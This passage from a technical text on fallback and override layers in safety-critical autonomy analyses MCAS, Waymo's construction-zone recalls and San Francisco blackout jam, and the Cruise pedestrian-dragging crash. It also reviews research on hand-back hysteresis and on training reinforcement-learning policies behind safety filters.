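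Each activation could move the tail by at most 2.5 degrees, but there was no limit on the number of activations. If a pilot undoes only 2.0 degrees each time, the tail is 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds.

The second crash was Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which went down shortly after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators reported that the left sensor's reading had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right sensor's was about 15. A simple check for implausible values could have caught that error, but it might have missed the one on the Lion Air flight, because an angle that is 21 degrees too high can still be plausible. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed both errors.

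In flight data, this kind of misfire appears as a steady or sudden difference between two sensors that should agree, while the fallback layer keeps acting and the operator keeps reversing it. The same pattern occurred on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, when the crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim. Their maintenance entry left out important symptoms, including the need to switch off the trim. A fallback layer should therefore report its own repeated activations rather than rely on the operator to describe them.

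Before US regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the rule in three ways. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

One bad sensor can now disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, which is the same weakness that two-out-of-two voting has. Regulators could accept this because pilots can fly the MAX safely without MCAS. But a driverless shuttle can't switch off its braking rule and keep driving when two distance sensors disagree.

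### Condition not foreseen: closed freeway lanes

In spring 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The sensors may have been working normally, so comparing them would not necessarily have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes three days of incidents:

- **April 11 and 19, Phoenix:** six cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones.
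- **May 18, San Francisco Bay Area:** seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

Waymo said the defect arose because the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a conflict between rules that may each be sensible alone. For example, a rule to move away from a stopped truck could send a car through a row of cones unless avoiding the cones has higher priority.

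Third, the system may detect the hazard but respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which cars on faster roads could slow down but not stop for a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

Such a gap appears in fleet data as clusters of incidents. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the incidents are not independent samples. Engineers should count distinct situations as well as cars, and treat a second car's error at the same site as a reason to close that site to the fleet.

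Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones, ranks them higher among freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, more than five weeks after the May restrictions. Slowing for a possible construction zone also creates a continuing risk, because a car that slows needlessly on a freeway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

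The remedy was apparently too narrow. On November 17, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the halt to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

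A rule added after an incident covers situations that resemble that incident. A more general trigger could slow the car whenever the road differs from the map or other traffic avoids a lane. That would catch some situations nobody has listed, but it would also fire for many harmless ones, such as faded markings. On freeways, using road agencies' schedules and reports from other cars to keep cars out of closures is probably safer than relying on the car to react well at 65 mph.

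### Many copies at once: the San Francisco blackout

Remote help works well when one car needs it, but requests from many cars at once can overwhelm staff. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Still, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked streets.

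Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They handled the first hours without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the system classified as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals.

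*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists the effects on other people. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because refusing new passengers did not move the cars that were already stuck. The agency cautions that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

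### Why a rare request becomes a jam

A shared cause can quickly overwhelm remote staff who normally have plenty of time. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote agents and each request takes two minutes, so the agents can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once every four hours, or about 3.3 requests a minute across the fleet. In ten minutes the agents receive about 33 requests, give or take 6, and could answer 100. If the cars' problems are unrelated, a long queue is extremely unlikely.

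Then the traffic lights fail, and every moving car asks once every 40 minutes. That is still rare for any one car, but the fleet now makes 20 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle. If *S* cars are stopped, the other 800 − *S* keep making requests, so the number of stopped cars changes each minute by

(800 − *S*)/40 − 10.

Starting from almost no stopped cars, this gives *S* = 400(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) after *t* minutes:

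| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars stopped | Time until a newly stopped car can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 90 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | about 210 | 21 minutes |
| 60 | about 310 | 31 minutes |
| Much later | 400 | 40 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because half the fleet is standing still and making no new requests. Halving the requests or doubling the number of agents would let the staff just about keep up.

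The number of agents in this example is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. The request rates and the two minutes are invented. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff step in.

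The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which makes the queue worse. An agent's answer is wasted if the car it clears is stuck behind another waiting car. If a third of the answers are wasted this way, the agents free only 6.7 cars a minute, and the number of stopped cars rises toward 530 instead of 400. Instead of answering requests in order of arrival, agents should first free the car at the front of each line and any car blocking an emergency vehicle.

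Smith also questions the fallback action. He argues that if a car waiting for help pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, the system may belong at level 3 rather than level 4. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Smith initially considered several explanations for the jam, including a wireless communications failure and overloaded staff, and Waymo's account supports the latter. Koopman likewise told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

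During a blackout, the log of any one self-driving car would look almost normal, showing that the car reached an unlit traffic light, asked for confirmation and waited. The fault shows only in figures for the whole fleet, such as confirmation requests per minute, the age of the oldest unanswered request and the number of cars stopped on the same street. Engineers can test for it by simulating a blackout with every car running at once.

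Regulators have so far added little. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and described a new system for ranking urgent problems, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which the utilities commission proposed in September, covers matters such as permits and airport service, not the blackout.

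Waymo's main fix is to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which lets the cars there cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. A fast response matters because, in the example above, about 90 cars are stuck after only ten minutes.

The drawback is that humans check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark intersections, just when traffic there is most chaotic. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and more than 7,000 crossings in one day are some evidence that the cars can manage with fewer. But humans had approved an unknown number of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would do alone. The cars also now share the same blackout marking, so if staff mark the wrong area or forget to remove the marking, every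 car there will be less cautious at the same time.

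## Carrying out the fallback and handing control back

Even when a trigger fires for a good reason, the fallback action can do harm of its own. Pulling over, for example, means moving a heavy vehicle just after something has gone wrong. Engineers have to answer four questions about every fallback action:

1. Are the facts it relies on still true?
2. What must the system keep sensing while the action runs?
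3. Who may interrupt it?
4. When may the learned policy resume control?

In the Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, the fallback relied on incorrect information, the car sensed too little while it moved, and the interruption came late.

### The Cruise crash second by second

Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the robotaxi's data. Exponent measured these times from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian:

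| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The software detects something in front of the car and commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
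| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the motion, and the car's traction control reacts |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a second fallback |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet farther on |

The software located impacts using the last positions it had tracked before contact. By then the laser scanners had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, bent toward the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It had also stopped classifying her as a person, but this made no difference because after a collision it treated any unclassified object like a pedestrian.

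A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe and called for stopping in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the spot. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though the impact was misclassified.

The second fallback worked partly by luck. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems interpreted the wheel mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that this mode slows the car gradually. The stop took three seconds, while braking at 7 m/s² would have taken half a second even from 7.7 mph.

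### What the reports established and what Koopman inferred

Exponent identified the false side-impact classification as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The reports contain less about why Cruise chose the rule. Luu's notes quote staff explaining that the software had detected a minor collision and that pulling over was the designed response. Emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work, and Koopman (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pullover in response to such criticism.

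The timing is consistent with complaints having led to the rule, but Koopman notes that the redacted report gives no reason for it beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Human drivers also pull over after minor collisions, so Cruise could have chosen the rule even if nobody had complained.

Stopping in place would have prevented the dragging, which Koopman believes made the pedestrian's injuries severely worse. It would not have prevented the impact or the front wheel running over her, and she would still have been under the car until rescuers freed her. They were on the scene within about eight minutes and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. Staying there would have disrupted other traffic little because the car was already in the outermost lane.

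Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the company's updated software would have kept the car stationary. It also estimates that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million. The crash is therefore some evidence for the more frequent end of the range.

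### Checking the facts before and during the maneuver

The robotaxi's data contradicted the side-impact classification. The software had commanded braking for something in front of the car a quarter of a second before impact, and a front wheel went over something and set off the anti-lock brakes a quarter of a second after. A simple consistency rule could have compared these signals with the classification and kept the car still when they conflicted.

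When the evidence conflicts, the better fallback is usually the one that doesn't depend on the disputed fact. For example, if a car has stopped and the evidence conflicts about where a person is, staying there doesn't require knowing the person's location, whereas pulling over is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or under it.

A fallback that moves the car also has to keep sensing. Under ISO's standard, collision avoidance keeps running during a minimal risk maneuver, but a system that looks for obstacles ahead may not detect a person who is already under the car. The best evidence in this crash came from the side camera, which showed the pedestrian's legs, and from the wheels, where traction control reacted two seconds before the second fallback began. After a collision, unexpected resistance should be enough reason to stop the car, even if it usually has a harmless cause, such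 as a wet road.

Moving slowly gives such a check time to work. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) travels another 2.7 meters before it stops, while a car moving at 1 m/s travels 0.6 meters.

### Who may interrupt a fallback

Cruise ranked its "degraded states" from 1 to 5 by how well the car could still drive. At level 3 the car pulls over. At level 4 it slows gradually and steers out of high-risk places such as intersections, and at level 5 it stops quickly in its lane. A worse fault can therefore interrupt the response to a milder one. For example, a wheel fault could cut short a pullover.

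This order is sensible for faults, but it doesn't account for who might get hurt. A car with no faults is not in a degraded state, even when a person is underneath it.

As a general rule, many people and systems should be able to stop the shuttle's fallback maneuver, but very few should be able to restart the vehicle. A passenger, a remote operator, a firefighter or another safety rule should each be able to halt a pullover. The planner should not be able to cancel it, because the planner may be what failed. If a firefighter has immobilized the shuttle, a remote operator should not be able to move it until the firefighter agrees. The rule needs exceptions where stopping is dangerous. On a railroad crossing, for example, a passenger's stop button should take effect only after the shuttle has cleared the tracks.

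Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car would likely have prevented the dragging. Exponent's figures make this less certain. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car began moving again 1.83 seconds after it hit the pedestrian. A driver who reacted only to that impact would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had almost three more seconds to respond, and might already have been braking.

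### Waiting for human confirmation

The robotaxi requested remote help but didn't wait for it. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Waiting for the connection would have added about three seconds to the initial stop, plus the time an operator would have needed to look at the video and decide. Koopman thinks a brief wait after a collision is justified, regardless of public pressure to keep lanes clear.

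Confirmation protects against dangers that the cameras show but the software fails to recognize. An operator looking at the left side camera could have seen the pedestrian's legs. If no camera had shown her, an operator might have made the same mistake as the software.

Operators can also misjudge what they see. Quinn Emanuel's investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, according to Fortune (2024). According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps. Yet Cruise first rated the crash as minor because of how the remote team had described it. Even if the robotaxi had waited, an operator in a hurry might have approved the pullover.

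Koopman recommends that nobody move the car until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. The screen could therefore prompt the operator to mark where the pedestrian is, and the car could stay still if the operator can't.

Waiting is risky because traffic may hit the stopped car. In the earlier invented figures, each minute stopped in the lane instead of on the shoulder added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If such a collision and injuring a trapped person are equally bad, waiting a minute is worthwhile when moving has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that injury. On a fast road where standing still is 100 times as dangerous, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. After the car hits a pedestrian, the chance that the person is under it is far higher than either threshold.

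The wait can last much longer if many cars request help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, so engineers also have to decide what the car does when nobody answers. After hitting a person, the car should stay where it is. Such collisions are rare, so a rule for them would rarely add to the backlog. At a dark traffic signal, crossing cautiously after a time limit may be better.

### Why one threshold causes rapid switching

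A brief intervention such as the shuttle's braking rule, unlike a minimal risk maneuver, needs a condition for automatically handing control back. Returning control as soon as the trigger condition no longer holds can make the two controllers alternate every few seconds or faster, which engineers call chattering.

Suppose the shuttle's planner fails to detect a truck ahead that is moving at 10 m/s, and keeps a target speed of 12 m/s. The braking rule fires when the gap falls below 20 meters and brakes at 6 m/s². After two-thirds of a second, the shuttle has slowed to 8 m/s and the gap is back to 20 meters, so the planner resumes control. It accelerates at 2 m/s², and two seconds later the shuttle is again doing 12 m/s with a gap of 20 meters, so the cycle repeats.

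A separate return threshold, known as hysteresis, lengthens the cycle. So does a minimum waiting time:

| Condition for hand-back | Speed at hand-back | Length of each cycle | Hard braking per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 20 m | 8 m/s | 2.7 s | 22 times |
| Gap of 24 m | 2.8 m/s | 14 s | 4 times |
| Gap of 30 m | 0 m/s | 25 s | 2.4 times |
| Gap of 20 m, and at least 5 s of braking | 0 m/s | 42 s | 1.4 times |

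Both fixes keep the brakes on for longer. With the five-second wait, the shuttle stands still in traffic for three seconds, which could cause a rear-end collision. A waiting time therefore works better when the backup controller can keep driving than when it can only brake. It would be better for the shuttle to match the truck's speed after the first hard braking and then hand back control.

The return threshold also has to allow for sensor noise. If the distance reading can be off by half a meter in either direction, a return threshold of 20.5 meters could still let a shuttle switch back and forth when nothing has moved.

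A trigger based on stopping distance has a different problem, which is that its condition clears once the vehicle stops, however close the obstacle is, because the stopping distance at a standstill is zero. In the earlier example, the shuttle stopped 0.9 meters short of an obstacle the planner had missed. If control returned at once, the planner would drive forward, the rule would trigger braking again, and the shuttle would approach the obstacle in smaller and smaller jerks. The return condition therefore has to check separately whether the danger has gone.

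### What recent Simplex designs require

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, describe a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of a planned path. After the backup takes over, the learned controller gets control back only if the backup has been in control for a minimum time and the robot's predicted next state is within the region from which the backup can recover.

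To set that time, they ran almost 1.2 million short simulations of the backup from different starting positions on 100 random paths. A run counted as recovered once the robot had stayed within 0.1 meters of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery within the allowed region took 12.45 seconds, so they used that as the minimum wait.

This is a long wait for the robot. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s it covers about 6 meters in 12.45 seconds, while the straight sections of one test track were only 7.5 and 10 meters long. If the backup takes over at a corner, it therefore drives most of the next straight too. The results on that track show the cost:

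| Controller | Farthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Learned controller with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit, a conventional controller | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

The backup kept the robot within the 1-meter limit, but the learned controller and backup together drove no faster than the backup alone. A conventional controller also met the limit, at almost twice the speed, so the learned controller had no clear advantage in this test. Jäger and colleagues attribute the low speed to both the long wait and an overly cautious takeover region. On a gently curving track, the fallback layer barely slowed the learned controller.

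Their simulations also missed the true worst case. They expected the backup to keep the robot within about 0.68 meters of the path, but with a deliberately undertrained learned controller the robot strayed 0.94 meters, because the track had sharper turns than the random paths. The true maximum recovery time could exceed 12.45 seconds for the same reason.

A newer design replaces the waiting time with a condition on the robot's state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses two regions. The backup takes over when the robot's predicted state would leave a large region from which the backup has been proved able to recover. Control returns only when the robot is well inside a much smaller region around the path.

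They measure how far off course the robot is with a function *V*, which combines its distance from the path and its heading error. *V* is zero when the robot is exactly on course, and the small region contains all states where *V* is at most *c*. Hand-back requires

*V* ≤ α*c*, with α between 0 and 1.

Because *V* grows with the square of the error, α = 0.5 means the error must shrink to about 71% of its value at the region's edge. If the edge were 0.4 meters from the path for a robot with the right heading, control would return at 0.28 meters.

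The robot can now return to the learned controller as soon as it has recovered, instead of always waiting as long as the slowest recovery would take. But the proof for the small region covers only the backup controller, so the learned controller may steer the robot straight back out of that region. The distance between the two regions slows repeated switching, and the takeover check keeps the robot safe.

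This design also has several backup controllers. During a recovery, the robot may switch only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time. With a finite list of backups, it can't keep switching indefinitely.

The shuttle could use a similar condition based on its state. It needs 26.25 meters to stop from 15 m/s with a half-second delay. After a hard stop, the layer could return full control once two separate sensors have both detected at least that much clear road for one second. If they detect only 10 meters, the layer could let the planner drive but cap its speed at about 8 m/s, so that the shuttle can stop within that distance.

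Neither condition repairs the planner, which resumes control without having learned anything from the intervention. If it still can't detect the truck, it will cause another intervention. The layer should therefore count its interventions and end the trip after perhaps the third in a minute. After any collision with a person, it should keep the shuttle stationary until someone has confirmed where that person is.

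## Training the learned policy together with the override

Overrides on the road don't change the shuttle's planner, because its weights are fixed there. Engineers can instead switch the override layer on during training, so that the planner learns from the interventions. Most work on this uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. The result depends heavily on the setup, and one easy mistake produces a planner that drives well only while the brake is there to correct it.

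### What the override hides

In the earlier wall example, a car is 2 meters from a wall and moving at 1 m/s, and a correcting filter limits its acceleration to 0.5 m/s². The filter sends 0.5 m/s² whether the policy proposes 1 m/s² or 0.6 m/s², so the car moves the same way and earns the same reward. Nothing in the training data favors the milder proposal. Without the filter, the policy might accelerate the car at 1 m/s², and after about 0.6 seconds the car could no longer stop in time.

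Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. The estimate is flat beyond the filter's limit, so it cannot guide the policy back toward safety. In a small example with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's proposals never reached the safe range, and even after correction they were not the best safe action.

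The filter also keeps dangerous states out of the training data, so the policy gets no practice at avoiding a crash once it is close to one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, used soft actor-critic, a standard RL method, to train simulated robots with a filter active. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

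Together, these effects make the policy likely to rely on the filter. The policy can earn full reward by heading straight for its goal while the filter steers around obstacles.

Engineers could avoid this by adding the filter only after training, but its corrections may then push the machine into states the policy has never experienced. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a control barrier filter often pushed a robot trained on demonstrations into unfamiliar states, from which the policy struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot but kept it on its planned path had a 37% higher success rate.

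### How much a policy can lean on its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this reliance directly. In their simulated task, a small round agent has to reach a goal in a walled square without hitting an obstacle. The policy sets the agent's velocity, and a control barrier filter corrects any velocity that would bring it too close too fast. They trained four versions of the policy and tested them in 1,000 random layouts:

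| Safety measure during training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only behind a filter performed almost perfectly with the filter on, but with it off, did worse than a policy trained with no safety measure. This is probably because the unprotected policy had crashed during training and learned from crashing.

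The penalty lowers the reward whenever the filter has to correct a proposal. If *u*₀ is the proposed command, *u* the corrected one and *a*·*u*₀ + *b* ≥ 0 the filter's condition, the policy receives the extra reward

min(*a*·*u*₀ + *b*, 0) + exp(−|*u*₀ − *u*|²/σ²) − 1.

The first term measures how badly the proposal breaks the condition. The rest depends on how far the filter had to move the command, and it lies between 0 and −1. The constant σ, which was 0.5 in this task, sets how quickly that part grows. In the wall example, *a* = −2 and *b* = 1, which gives:

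| Proposed acceleration | Acceleration sent | First term | Remaining terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −1.63 |

The car moves identically in the last two rows, but training now favors the milder proposal.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement with the filter off. The gap between 91.9% and 92.7% is well within chance for 1,000 test runs. Adding the filter during training still prevented crashes during training and sped up learning, and it may also make the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion, success with the filter off was 91.7% for the policy trained with both measures and 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

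The 51.4% baseline is rather weak. The agent lost only 1 point for a collision but could earn up to 20 for a single step toward the goal, so a larger collision penalty might have produced a much better unprotected policy. The safety penalty had a weight of 100. Yang and colleagues also don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, and in reinforcement learning they can vary a lot.

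They recommend their method for robots that can't run a filter reliably because their computers are too slow or their sensors too noisy. After training with both measures, a humanoid robot walked around obstacles without a filter, even when its commands would have led to a collision, and climbed stairs 0.3 meters high. They report no success rates for these demonstrations. In the navigation task, turning off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so training with the penalty doesn't justify removing a filter that works.

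The penalty also seems to work less well with groups of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL without a filter on three robots that had to pass each other and four obstacles. When each robot detected only its surroundings and controlled its acceleration, 44% of episodes had collisions.

Their own method had no collisions in this setting, nor in any of the 1,800 test episodes with local sensing. It learns only from the commands the filter sent. It also generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide and trains the policy to copy the filter's output there, so the policy can practice near-crashes without putting any robot at risk. The method was less reliable when the robots observed the whole scene, with collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

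Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't build up when the policy sets velocity directly. Suppose the filter requires d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*, and the policy never breaks this condition by more than ν. If *h* starts at zero or above, it can't fall below −ν/*k*, because d*h*/d*t* can't be negative at that value. Engineers who know ν can therefore compensate for the error with a wider safety margin.

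### Why a perfect filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter can correct the policy throughout training without limiting how good the policy can become.

The setup is an ordinary decision process. In state *s* the policy picks an action *a* and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the system moves to a new state *s*′ with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. Each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. Some states are failures that the system must never reach, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the safe set.

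A perfect filter φ has two properties:

1. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged, which makes it the least restrictive filter possible.

The *filtered decision process* treats this filter as part of the world. When the policy picks *a*, both the reward and the next state depend on φ(*s*, *a*) instead. The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the system's behavior stay the same over time. It then has three parts:

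- The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
- A policy that is within ε of the best possible result in the filtered process is also within ε of the best policy that never fails, provided it runs behind the same filter.

The third part follows from comparing two equations. The best achievable value in the filtered process, *V*(*s*), satisfies

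*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s*′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. As *a* runs through all actions, φ(*s*, *a*) runs through exactly the safe ones. The first property excludes unsafe actions, and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions in the original process. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best values in the two processes are equal. Running a policy behind the filter in the original process also earns exactly what the policy earned in the filtered one.

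The second property protects performance. If the shuttle's filter also blocked every speed above 5 m/s, the shuttle would still be safe, but slower than under the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, using two filters built around a learned fallback policy. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe stop. There were no safety violations during training with this filter. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred when training without a filter. With either filter, the final policy earned at least as much reward as one trained without a filter.

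### Where real filters fall short

The theorem's assumptions fail in several ways in practice:

- **The filter is too strict.** In the wall example, the control barrier filter forbids accelerating at 1 m/s², although the car could do so for another half a second and still stop. The filter in CBF-RL is restrictive in the same way.
- **The filter makes mistakes.** A neural network may misjudge a state, and a detector may miss a pedestrian.
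- **The world changes.** Brakes wear, roads freeze, and other drivers adapt to the shuttle.
- **No safe action exists.** A hard shove can put a robot outside the safe set, where a perfect filter has nothing to choose from.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last case. If its learned filter finds no acceptable action, it aims for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. When the researchers pushed a humanoid robot hard next to boxes that stood in for a person, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the boxes.

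*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that the filter keeps acting outside the operational design domain but no longer guarantees anything there.

The theorem also describes only the final result of training and doesn't bound how long training takes. It assumes that the learning algorithm converges, but the flat estimates described by Markgraf and colleagues can prevent convergence in practice.

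### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem applies to a policy that keeps its filter. With its filter, the filter-only policy in CBF-RL succeeded 98.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 99.0% of the policy with the penalty. The 38.7% is for the filter-only policy without its filter, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also helps explain the policy's reliance on the filter. Every proposal that the filter turns into the best safe action has the same value in the filtered process, so an optimal policy may propose an unsafe action at every step, as long as the filter corrects it to the best safe one.

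If the filter will stay on after training, there is good evidence for training the policy with it. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, which exposes the policy to the filter's corrections during training, with a version that doesn't. Both used the filter when tested. On a simulated driving task, the policy trained with corrections earned an average reward of 19.2 and had no safety violations. The other earned 9.0 and was safe in 98.4% of runs.

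A policy doesn't always come to rely on its override, even when corrections carry no penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a simulated drifting car, trained behind a filter designed to keep the car within the track. Early in training, the filter corrected the planner heavily, and the car could still stray so far from its path that the run ended early. Later the filter corrected the planner much less, although its corrections carried no penalty. One likely reason is that the reward already favored staying close to the path, so driving that earned a high reward was mostly safe too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could omit the filter after enough training when computing time is short. Given the CBF-RL result, engineers should first test the planner without it.

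### Retraining from overrides

A policy can also learn from overrides after its initial training. In the original Simplex architecture, the backup controller stays in charge after it takes over, and nothing corrects the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the advanced controller and adds ways to retrain it and return control to it.

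While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not carried out. A simulator predicts the state that each proposed action would have led to one step later. If that state is outside the region from which the backup can recover, the proposal receives a large negative reward. The network trains on these examples and later regains control.

The training examples have to include the network's own proposals, even those the backup overrides. Phan and colleagues showed this with controllers trained to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, they replaced each unsafe proposal with the backup's action and trained on the replacement. In the other, they trained on the unsafe proposal itself and penalized it. They then tested both versions from 1,000 starting positions without letting the backup intervene. The version trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action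 in every run, usually within about 15 steps. The version trained with penalties never did so in runs of 500 steps. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms.

They also retrained a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which led to about 71,000 small updates to the network. This is how the network did by itself in 1,000 test runs after different numbers of updates:

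| Updates | Unsafe proposal | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

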